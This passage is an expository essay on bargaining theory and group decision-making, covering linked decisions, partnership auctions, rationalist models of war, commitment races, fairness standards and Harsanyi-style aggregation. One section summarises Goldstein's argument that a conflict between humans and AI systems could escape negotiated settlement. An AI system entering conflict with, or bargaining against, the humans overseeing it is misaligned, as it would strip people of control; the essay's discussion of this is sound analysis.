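People who make many deals have another way to get closer to the frontier. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) consider a seller whose cost for each object is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer whose value is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. They negotiate over many objects at once. The seller must report each possible cost for exactly a fifth of the objects, and the buyer must do the same with each possible value. They trade each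 object whose reported value is higher than its reported cost, at the average of the two.

If there were only one object, the buyer would be tempted to report a low value. With many, the rule fixes how often the buyer reports each number, so a buyer who reports 0.2 for an object worth 1 must report a higher number for some object worth less. The buyer's expected total payment depends only on these frequencies. Lying can therefore change which objects the buyer gets but not what they expect to pay, so they do best by getting the objects they value most.

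The buyer will rarely have each value for exactly a fifth of the objects, so some reports have to be false. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this matters less as the number of objects grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosens a bound in the published paper's definition of approximately truthful reporting, but confirms that the fraction of lies still approaches zero. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for buyers and sellers in which the losses shrink exponentially.

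Linking decisions works even without money. Suppose two colleagues disagree on two decisions. If they vote on each separately and break ties by coin toss, each may lose the one they care about most. If each is instead asked to name the decision that matters more to them, they can trade, and neither can claim to care more about both.

The method requires the decisions to be independent of each other and the parties to know in advance how often each value should occur. A buyer who values everything at 0.2 after a bad year would still have to report a value of 1 for a fifth of the objects.

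How ownership is initially divided also affects whether rational agents reach the frontier. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who own a business together and want the one who values it most to buy out the rest. If two partners own half each, neither knows whether they will end up buying or selling. They therefore have less to gain from lying about the business's value, because exaggerating it helps a seller but hurts a buyer, and understating it does the reverse.

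Suppose that each partner's value for the whole business is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If one partner owns a share r, the same kind of calculation as before shows that the partners must together gain an average of 1/12 + (r − 1/2)² to report their values honestly. Giving the business to the partner who values it more creates an average gain of 1/6, whatever the shares are. With equal shares, the partners need only 1/12, which is less than the gain available. If one partner owns everything, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's case, they need 1/3. The amount needed equals 1/6 when the larger share is about 79 percent, the limit that Cramton and colleagues report.

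Cramton and colleagues also describe an auction that works whenever efficient trade is possible. With two equal partners, the higher bidder gets the business and pays the other the difference between their bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value v bids v²/2. If the partners' values are 0.8 and 0.4, they bid 0.32 and 0.08, so the buyer pays 0.24 for a half share worth 0.4 to the buyer and 0.2 to the seller.

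The idea for this work came from a US Federal Communications Commission plan to award mobile phone licences by lottery. A lottery creates a single owner, who may then fail to resell the licence to someone who values it more. Cramton and colleagues suggest that applicants would do better to join forces, win the lottery for certain, and auction the licence among themselves.

But negotiators usually can't choose who owned what before they met. Even equal shares may not be enough if one partner's information affects what the business is worth to the other, as when only one has seen the accounts. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* reviews research on such cases and finds that differences in information play a major role.

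### Groups that need everyone's consent

*The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) shows that adding buyers and sellers makes a market more efficient. Cramton and colleagues report that a market with six traders on each side and uniformly distributed values can realise 99.31 percent of the possible gains. In a large market, a trader who asks for too much loses the deal to a competitor.

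In 1990, the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that when a project needs everyone's consent, the chance that a group carries it out can fall to zero as the group grows, even if the project is worthwhile.

Suppose a project costs 0.25 per person, and each person's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average value is twice the cost, so a large group should almost always go ahead. But nobody knows anyone else's value, and anyone who expects to lose can refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite's method gives roughly these results.

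| People in the group | How often the project is worth its cost | How often the best attainable rule carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99% | about 21% |
| 100 | practically always | less than once in 10,000 |

In a group of 100, one person's report of how much they value the project almost never decides whether it goes ahead. So anyone could report a value of zero, pay nothing, and still enjoy the project if the others paid for it. People will report honestly only if the group charges those with high values hardly more than those with none, and then it can't raise the money. Governments avoid this problem by taxing people who haven't agreed to pay.

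### War as a failed negotiation

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight when war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would prefer to war any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70. The width of this range, 20, equals the two sides' combined costs, so a deal that both prefer to fighting always exists if war is costly and the territory can be divided.

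Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses Fearon's model to explain how the two sides can miss such a deal. They may disagree about how likely each is to win. If A believes its chance is 80 percent, it won't accept less than 70. If B believes A's chance is only 50 percent, it won't concede more than 60, so no deal is acceptable to both. Comparing evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a secret weapon may lose its value once the enemy has seen it.

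Rational states may fight even if they agree about the odds. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 40, and thinks both equally likely. If A demands 70, B accepts in either case. If A demands all 100, B accepts only if its cost is 40. Demanding 100 gives A an even chance of getting 100 or a war worth 50, an average of 75, so A does better by risking war. B would like to prove that its cost is only 10, but it would claim that even if its cost were 40.

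A commitment problem arises when a deal everyone would welcome fails because someone would later gain by breaking it and nothing would stop them. Goldstein emphasises changes in power as a cause. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a war gets everything from then on. A would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 percent chance next year. Fighting still costs each side 10.

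If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If B waits, A could get 80 by fighting next year, so A would leave B no more than 20. Even if A gave B everything this year, B would get only 120 in total, so B attacks. Both would have preferred a peaceful agreement that gave B 140 and A 60 over the two years, because A can expect only 50 from war. But A would have no reason to honour that agreement once it was stronger. Neither side has private information in this example, and B attacks because it can foresee how little A would leave it next year.

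Goldstein argues that conflict between humans and AI systems would be especially prone to these failures, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow quickly. The two sides might also struggle to limit a war, since AI systems may have no cities, civilians or borders that both sides could agree to spare. Goldstein's proposed remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth.

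Bargaining can also break down when everyone's preferences are known but their actions are hard to see. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022), one player claims some resources, and the other sees the claim imperfectly and either accepts or contests it. If the second player never contested, the first would claim everything, so there must be some risk of conflict. This risk grows as the observation gets noisier.

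### Pretending to be stubborn

In 2000, the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul studied bargaining in which a few people are obstinate, meaning they always demand the same share and never accept less. Rational people then have a reason to act obstinate too, hoping the other side will give in.

Suppose two players are dividing a dollar and both demand 60 cents. Each thinks there is the same small chance that the other is obstinate. A player who gives in gets 40 cents immediately. A player who holds out gets 20 cents more if the other gives in first, but otherwise loses value to delay. In equilibrium, each rational player gives in at a random time, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between giving in and waiting. Giving in at once is worth 40 cents, so each rational player can expect only 40 cents on average. Together they expect about 80 cents' worth from the dollar and lose the rest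 to delay.

Players who make modest demands do better in such a standoff. If one player asks for 51 cents and the other for 60, the player asking for 60 loses more by holding out, because accepting would bring 49 cents now, while the other player would get only 40. The player asking for 51 must therefore be more likely to concede at any moment to keep the other indifferent between waiting and accepting, so if this player still hasn't conceded, they soon look really obstinate. When obstinate people are rare but might make many different demands, this pushes rational players towards demands that are nearly compatible. Abreu and Gul proved that the delay then disappears as the chance of meeting an obstinate person approaches zero. Loss from delay is therefore mainly a concern when people can't rule out that the other side will never move.

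### Racing to commit

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to compromise. For example, a union leader who has publicly promised not to accept less than a certain wage may get that wage, because everyone can see how much backing down would hurt the leader. But if both sides make incompatible promises before learning of each other's, they may be unable to reach a deal.

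Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and each must decide whether to commit to demanding 80 without knowing what the other has decided. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If one commits, that agent gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both commit, they get nothing. In some equilibria, one agent commits and the other gives way, but the agents may have no way to tell which of them should give way. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each commits 60 percent of the time, so both get nothing 36 percent of the time and each averages 32 instead of 50. The economist Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that rational bargainers can reach an impasse in this way even if they can sometimes accept a penalty to back out of their commitments.

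In one version of this problem, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has called a "commitment race", agents compete to commit early. An agent that visibly commits first can leave the other with no better choice than to give way. So each has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought much about the situation or learned what the other wants. An agent might even avoid learning about the other's commitments, so that the other can't use them to influence it.

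*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that smart agents probably won't join races to commit first, because they can adopt policies that leave others nothing to gain from making commitments against them. A commenter replies that the threatener can reason the same way as the target. The target wants to refuse whatever the threatener does, so that threats are useless, and the threatener wants to threaten whatever the target does, so that refusing is useless. Something else must then decide who gives way. The commenter suggests that targets might gain an advantage by working together, but that other differences could favour threateners.

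### Disagreeing about what is fair

Negotiators may also hold out because they believe an offer is unfair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. This leaves some deals open to agents who honestly disagree about fairness, without rewarding anyone for inventing a self-serving idea of it.

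Yudkowsky's example is four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Two agents who always cooperate get 12 each, and two who always betray get 8 each. Suppose one agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, and the other thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. If the first accepted (11, 13), others would learn to ask for more. But it can safely accept (10, 11), because the other agent then gets less than the 12 it would have got from the split the first considers fair. Both agents still get more than 8, although they fall short of the Pareto frontier.

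Yudkowsky later gave a version that uses chance, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* adapts to dividing 10 dollars. A proposes a split, and if B refuses, neither gets anything. B thinks 5 dollars each is fair. If A offers 4 and keeps 6, B accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, so A would have done better to offer 5. The following table shows the upper limits on B's probability of accepting larger demands. B should stay slightly below these limits, by a margin that grows with A's demand.

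| A keeps | B is offered | Limit on B's chance of accepting | A's average | B's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 5.00 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 71% | 5.00 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 2 | 63% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 56% | 5.00 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

B's policy resists exploitation only because B sometimes destroys value. If B always accepted 4 dollars, A could keep 6 by claiming to think that split was fair. Always refusing would prevent this, but then an honest disagreement about a single dollar would cost the two of them the full 10 dollars. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the same disagreement costs them less than 2 dollars on average.

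In the comments on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule in which each agent gets what the other considers fair for it. If A thinks the right split is 6 dollars for A and 4 for B, while B thinks it is 5 each, A gets 5 and B gets 4, and they lose only 1 of the 10 dollars. But A gets 5 whether it thinks B deserves 4 dollars or nothing, so an agent that enjoyed hurting others even slightly would leave B with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, even a small extra penalty for unfairness deters such agents.

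Second offers create another difficulty. Suppose A first demands 9 of the 10 dollars, which B accepts half the time, and offers an equal split whenever B refuses. A then averages 7 dollars and B only 3. B can prevent this by refusing to reopen the talks, but then B will also miss good deals when A has an honest reason for making a better offer, such as learning that its alternatives are worse than it thought. And if A can make the same demand of someone else, it may lose almost nothing from an occasional refusal. Yudkowsky notes that B must take such alternatives into account.

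The rule also doesn't specify what B should consider fair. *Cooperative Oracles* extends Yudkowsky's approach to games with any number of players by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, but also takes these sets as given.

A later proposal, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, is a standard of fairness that is harder to manipulate with threats. Suppose two agents can pay each other. The agent with the initiative claims as much as it can while leaving the other just enough to make cooperating worthwhile, and the other takes any gain that remains. Each agent's ROSE value is the average of what it would get with and without the initiative. This value stays the same if either agent acquires a button that simply destroys some of the other's utility whatever the other does, so an agent gains nothing by acquiring one.

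If agents can't pay each other, the ROSE value uses the weights at a point on the frontier as an exchange rate between their utilities. The agents who share a machine and a storeroom would get nothing without a deal. If their utilities count equally, the best total is 60. Whichever agent has the initiative would claim 40 and leave 20, so each averages 30 across the two cases, which gives the deal at (30, 30). If B could reduce A's utility from a breakdown to −100, Nash's solution would move to about (10, 37), rewarding B for the threat, but (30, 30) would still satisfy the ROSE conditions.

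The ROSE value has weaknesses, however. If A's utility counts three times as much as B's, the same method gives about (33, 20), which is also on the frontier. By symmetry, (20, 33) is another such point, so the agents still have to agree on one of three ROSE points. An agent can also benefit from a threat that harms the other only if the other refuses to give in, although the reward depends on what the threatener gains, not on how much harm it could do. Finally, a standard of fairness leads to the frontier only if both agents adopt it.

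### Which obstacles would yield to better reasoning?

Some failures to reach the frontier are mistakes. States that have the same evidence but disagree about who would win a war could avoid fighting by analysing the evidence better. More capable negotiators should also be better at noticing which decisions they could link, designing auctions to divide what they own, and finding complicated deals. They may also be able to work out another party's hidden cost from its past behaviour, so that it is no longer private.

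But if the cost remains hidden, better reasoning won't recover the trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyers and sellers lose, because they already reason perfectly. It also won't stop the war between states whose relative power is about to change, where B attacks only because it correctly foresees what A will do. Preventing these losses requires evidence the other side can check or promises it can rely on. AI systems that could read each other's code or make binding commitments might have both.

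Reaching agreement is harder when there are several good deals to choose from. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might still have gone to war in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Equally intelligent agents can have different ideas of what is fair, or start with different beliefs about whether a threat is a bluff. They could negotiate about which standard of fairness to use, but each standard favours one of them, so they would face the same problem again. They might instead reason their way to principles that both can accept, but their developers may not have made them inclined to do so.

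Greater knowledge might even make agreement harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an argument by the political scientist Oran Young that negotiators who know where the frontier is will immediately fight for the best place on it. Those who don't know have more reason to look together for deals that help both. They may settle short of the frontier, but they are less likely to end up in a long stalemate.

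## If every deal is on the frontier, does the group have one utility function?

Even if a group overcomes all these obstacles and every deal it makes is on the frontier, it may not have a single utility function. Two theorems seem to imply that it must have one, a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Both are correct, but groups of negotiators often don't meet their assumptions.

### Why every efficient deal has weights behind it

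A and B could reach any point on their frontier because they could gamble between deals. Without gambling, some efficient deals don't maximize a weighted sum of utilities for any choice of weights. Suppose the only possible deals are (40, 0), (0, 40) and (15, 15), and A and B can't toss a coin. Then (15, 15) is Pareto-optimal, because each of the others leaves someone with nothing. But if A's weight is w and B's is 1, its weighted sum is 15w + 15, which is always less than the larger of 40w and 40, the sums for the other two deals. If A and B can toss a coin between those two deals, they get 20 each on average, and (15, 15) is no longer efficient.

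Lotteries make the feasible set convex, which means that a straight line between any two feasible points stays inside the set. For any point P on the frontier, the points that both parties prefer to P fill the region above and to the right of it, and none of them is feasible. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap, so one separates this region from the feasible set. The line passes through P and can't slope upwards, or it would cut into the region that both prefer. All points on the line therefore have the same weighted sum of the two parties' utilities, for some weights that aren't negative. Every feasible point lies on the line or below it, so none has a higher weighted sum than P.

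Conversely, any outcome that maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities is on the frontier if every weight is positive, since a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum. If B's weight is zero, the outcome may be off the frontier, because the group could throw away something only B wanted without lowering the sum.

The points can also represent whole policies, which specify what to do after anything that might happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers a machine that serves several people over many steps. If the machine can use a random number to choose its policy at the start, the set of expected utilities is convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the people's expected utilities. *A fungibility theorem* applies the same result to one person whose values conflict.

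The result doesn't explain where the weights come from. In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, one reader asks why anyone who had found a deal by Nash's rule would then work out its weights and build a machine to maximise the weighted sum. The machine would only find the same deal, and if the available deals changed, it might no longer choose the one Nash's rule would pick.

### Harsanyi's theorem

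Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group's ranking of all lotteries instead of a single choice. He proved that if the members and the group all maximise expected utility and agree on the probabilities, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

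Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a simple version of the proof that also works for the machine and the storeroom. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives A the machine and B the storeroom, and tails gives them both nothing.
- Heads gives only A something, the machine, and tails gives only B something, the storeroom.

In both tosses, A has an even chance of the machine and B has an even chance of the storeroom. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be too. If we set the group's utility to zero when both get nothing, its utility when both get something must equal its utility when only A does plus its utility when only B does. If B always gets nothing, the group should rank A's gambles as A does, so its utility is a fixed multiple of A's. That multiple is A's weight, and we can find B's the same way.

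Harsanyi's assumptions require the group to be indifferent between a gamble in which both members win or lose together and one in which exactly one member wins. A group that cared about equality might prefer the first, because it guarantees that the members end up equal.

This version of the proof assumes that one member's outcome can change without affecting the other's. More generally, the members' expected utilities determine the group's, because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. For the group, as for each member, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. Only a linear function preserves these averages, so the group's utility must be a linear function of the members' utilities. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gives a proof that uses a separating hyperplane, the equivalent of the separating line in more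 dimensions. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call Harsanyi's initial proof faulty, but the theorem is sound.

The indifference condition alone allows negative weights, so the group could prefer an outcome because it is worse for one of its members. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato lists what stronger conditions add. If the group accepts any change that no member objects to, no weight is negative. If it also strictly prefers every change that helps someone and hurts nobody, all weights are positive. The ratios between the weights are unique if each member cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent.

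The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the group maximises expected utility. It also doesn't determine the weights or show that the sum measures how well off people are. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) discuss Amartya Sen's objection that these utilities are designed to predict choices between lotteries and need not measure welfare, and they defend a link between the two under further assumptions. This dispute matters for ethics, but a group can act like one agent even if its objective is unrelated to welfare.

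Some members may also have incomplete preferences, meaning that they neither rank some pairs of options nor consider them equally good. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend the theorem to this case in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, but the group may then need a set of weightings instead of one.

### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell give an example of what can happen when people disagree. Alice and Bob have a robot that is about to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

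If they share the cake, each gets 20. They could instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this bet ex ante, that is, given their beliefs before they see the cake.

A robot that looked at the cake and then maximised a sum with fixed weights could not carry out this policy:

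| Alice's share of the total weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake or shares it | 20 at most | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Shares the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake or shares it | 20 to 30 | 20 at most |
| More than 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

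Even if the robot used the colour to break ties, at least one of them would expect no more than 20.

To carry out the bet, the robot has to change the weights. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. The robot should give Alice the whole cake because her weight is more than twice Bob's. If each had been only 60 percent sure of their colour, the ratio would have been 1.5 to 1, and the robot would have shared the cake.

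Small disagreements can shift the weights a lot over time. If Alice assigns a probability of 60 percent to each outcome that occurs and Bob assigns 50 percent, her weight relative to his grows by a fifth each time. After ten observations, it has grown more than sixfold.

This assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob found out that Alice had already seen the cake, he would probably stop betting. The agreement must also still bind them once they know the colour, because the loser would then prefer to share.

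Critch and Russell describe a single agent for which the robot's policy is also optimal. This agent believes a hidden coin toss has put it either in the world as Alice sees it, where only her utility counts, or in the world as Bob sees it, where only his does. Seeing a red cake makes Alice's world more likely, so the agent serves Alice. An outsider could therefore interpret the robot as one expected-utility maximiser, but only if its preferences about who gets the cake may depend on whose view of the world is right. It doesn't combine a single belief about the colour with a fixed degree of concern for each owner.

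Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) found that this problem applies to groups in general. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) summarises their results. When members differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group with its own probabilities and utility function generally can't respect every unanimous preference unless it simply follows one member. Suppose a group weights Alice and Bob equally. The bet gives one of them a whole cake, for a total of 30, while sharing gives a total of 40. Whatever the group believes about the colour, it must therefore prefer sharing, although both members prefer the bet.

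Gilboa and colleagues reply that a group need not respect every unanimous preference. Suppose two men are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so each wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. If both think this, they can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason for society to favour the duel. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to follow unanimous indifference between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of their outcomes. They prove that society's utility function must then be a weighted combination of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted combination of the members' probabilities.

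The resulting group has one set of beliefs and one utility function, but its choices may not be Pareto-optimal when judged by its members' own beliefs. If it gives equal weight to Alice's and Bob's beliefs and utilities, it shares the cake and each gets 20, although each would have expected 27 from the bet.

Averaging beliefs also causes trouble when the group learns something. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, changes the duel so that one gentleman, here called Jones, doesn't mind dying and values losing at 0, while the other, Smith, still values losing at −5. If their utilities get equal weight, the group values a win for Smith at 0.5 and a win for Jones at −2. Jones wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. They then learn that he doesn't have a better weapon.

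| | Smith is stronger | Jones is stronger | Jones has a better weapon | Value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, before the news | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Jones, before the news | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Their average, before the news | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| That average, updated on the news | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The average of their updated beliefs | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.19 |

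The group favours the duel if it updates its own beliefs, but opposes the duel if its members update first and it then averages their beliefs. A geometric average avoids this dependence on order. For each possibility, the group takes the square root of the product of the two members' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After the news, the group's probability that Smith is stronger is about 0.80, whichever order it follows.

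Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group that updates rationally must combine its members' utilities linearly and their beliefs geometrically. So a group can be fully rational even when its members disagree. But Dietrich requires the group to respect unanimous indifference only when its members agree on all probabilities. Before the news, Smith and Jones both wanted to fight, and a group following Dietrich's rules would have overruled them. Dietrich conjectures that if the group also had to meet Gilboa and colleagues' condition, it would have to adopt a single member's beliefs.

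### Different patience

Members of a group can agree about every fact and still disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose two partners share everything they consume. Each year of delay multiplies the value of a unit of utility by 0.5 for the impatient partner and by 0.9 for the patient one. They weight their utilities equally and must choose between 10 units for each partner at time 1 and 13.5 units for each at time 2.

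At time 0, the earlier reward scores 10 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 14 and the later one scores 13.5 × (0.25 + 0.81) = 14.31, so they plan to wait. But if they choose again at time 1 with equal weights, the earlier reward scores 10 + 10 = 20 and the later one scores 13.5 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 18.9. They now abandon the plan, although neither partner's preferences have changed.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that such reversals are hard to avoid. If members have different discount factors, which measure how much they value the next period relative to the current one, any non-dictatorial method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences must be time-inconsistent. In the published version (2015), they also show that non-dictatorial voting leads to intransitive decisions, in which a group might choose one plan over a second, the second over a third, and the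 third over the first.

When a group maximises a weighted sum, the inconsistency is a bias towards the present. Together, the two partners discount the first year by a factor of 0.70, the average of their individual factors. But the impatient partner cares so little about distant years that the patient one largely decides how the group trades one against another, and by the eleventh year the group's factor is almost 0.90.

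Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines two requirements: that the group sticks to its plans, and that it ranks future plans the same way whatever the date. A group that drops the second requirement can still stick to its plans, provided it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year.

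At time 1, the partners' weights should therefore be 0.5 and 0.9. The earlier reward then scores 10 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 14 and the later one scores 13.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 14.31, the same as at time 0. But after ten years, the patient partner's weight is about 357 times the impatient partner's.

These shifting weights correspond to fixed weights on what each person gets over their whole life, as valued from the starting date. Millner and Heal illustrate this with identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who split an inheritance equally at 60. Ada is impatient and spends most of her half in ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who starts afresh with equal weights when the twins are 70 would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, but a planner who sticks to the original plan would not.

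In Jackson and Yariv's experiments, three quarters of the people who chose for a group favoured the present, and less than 2 percent were time-consistent as Jackson and Yariv define it. Millner and Heal point out that the participants chose only once, between fixed options, so the experiments couldn't show whether people would later abandon a plan. Millner and Heal think it is more plausible that a group will stick to its plan when its members stay the same, as in a household, and that it will start afresh when one generation succeeds another.

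### A new bargain each time

Even members with the same beliefs and the same patience can lack a common objective if they bargain separately over each decision. Under Nash's solution, the weights that fit a deal are inversely proportional to the members' gains over the disagreement point. The solution maximizes the product of these gains, so a small move from it along the frontier that raises A's gain by 1 percent lowers B's by about 1 percent. If A gains 5 and B gains 15, B gives up three units for each unit that A gets, and these changes balance only if A's utility has three times the weight of B's. A's good outside offer tripled A's weight because it reduced what A gained from a deal.

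The weights can change even if the disagreement point stays the same. Suppose A and B negotiate over the 10 hours on the machine in spring and the 10 units of storage in autumn, and get nothing from a good if they can't agree on how to divide it. In each season, an equal split maximises the product of their gains. This gives A 15 and B 5 in spring, then A 5 and B 15 in autumn. Each division is on the frontier for the good they are discussing. But each gets only 20 in total, and would have got 30 if A had taken all the hours and B all the storage. The ratio of A's weight to B's is 1/3 in spring and 3 in autumn, so no fixed weights fit both deals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives an equal split in each season, so using another bargaining rule would not necessarily help.

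### Fairness and the coin toss

A group may also depart from expected utility because it cares how its members' chances compare. Suppose a group always maximises the product of its members' utilities, as Nash's rule does when the disagreement point is (0, 0). The outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a product of zero, but a fair coin toss between them gives each member an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. So the group strictly prefers the toss to either outcome.

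An expected-utility maximiser values a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their values, so it cannot prefer the toss to both outcomes, as the group does. The group's preference violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same chance of a third should not change how they rank. The group is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Mixing each equally with (0, 1) turns the first into a fair toss between the two outcomes and leaves the second as (0, 1) for certain. Under the axiom, the group should be indifferent between these too, but it prefers the toss.

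The toss is Pareto-optimal, and it also maximises a weighted sum with equal weights, although each of the two outcomes scores just as high. An outsider who saw the group toss a coin could therefore think it was an expected-utility maximiser that happened to be indifferent. The outsider could tell the difference if the group gave something up to toss the coin, or if it reconsidered afterwards. Once the toss has assigned everything to one member, the group faces the same problem as before and by its own rule should toss again, so it will never hand anything over unless it sticks to the first result.

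The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant argues that such groups can be rational and that we should drop the independence axiom. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either. The following utilities fit the story.

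| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the products are 3 and 8, so the couple chooses Boston. But suppose they plan before they know whether Bob will get the job, and intend to go to California if he does. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 18.0. With Boston, they expect 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. They now choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does so well if he gets the job. By the independence axiom, the chance of California should not affect their choice between the other two cities.

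A common argument for the axiom is that others could exploit a couple like this. If the job falls through, they would prefer Boston to Atlanta if they were choosing afresh, so someone could charge them a small fee to switch. Garrabrant replies that they won't want to switch, because they agreed to Atlanta as part of a plan that was fair to both of them.

*On The Independence Axiom* uses a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond to explain what this reply gives up. Agents who always follow their plans and ignore possibilities that can no longer happen must satisfy independence. Garrabrant's couple keeps to its plan because it still takes into account the California job that Bob might have had. A group can therefore reject independence without being easy to exploit, if its members can resist reopening the question.

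One could defend the axiom by counting moving to Atlanta after Bob had a good chance of a job in California as a different outcome from moving there without that chance, but if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, any group has a utility function, even a crowd leaving a stadium. A more practical objection is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant accepts that a couple who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities, but assumes that this couple can't.

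Once the couple has made its plan, it can look like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Going to California if possible and otherwise to Atlanta maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for any ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 3 to 9. Choosing Boston when California was never possible does so only for ratios of 3 or less. At exactly 3, Atlanta and Boston tie, but the couple strictly preferred Atlanta in the first case and Boston in the second, so no single ratio fits both choices. We can therefore see that the couple departs from expected utility only by comparing its choices across different sets of options. As in repeated bargaining, its weights depend on which options are available.

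### One agreement or many

An efficient group will act like one expected-utility maximiser if its members share the same beliefs, agree in advance on a single policy for all their future decisions, and are bound to follow it. The supporting-weights result then applies to the policy as a whole. The same weights fit every later decision, because a change that raised the weighted sum in any situation the group had a chance of facing would also have raised the sum at the start. The weights apply to the members' utilities as valued at the time of signing, so if members differ in patience, the group must keep discounting from that date.

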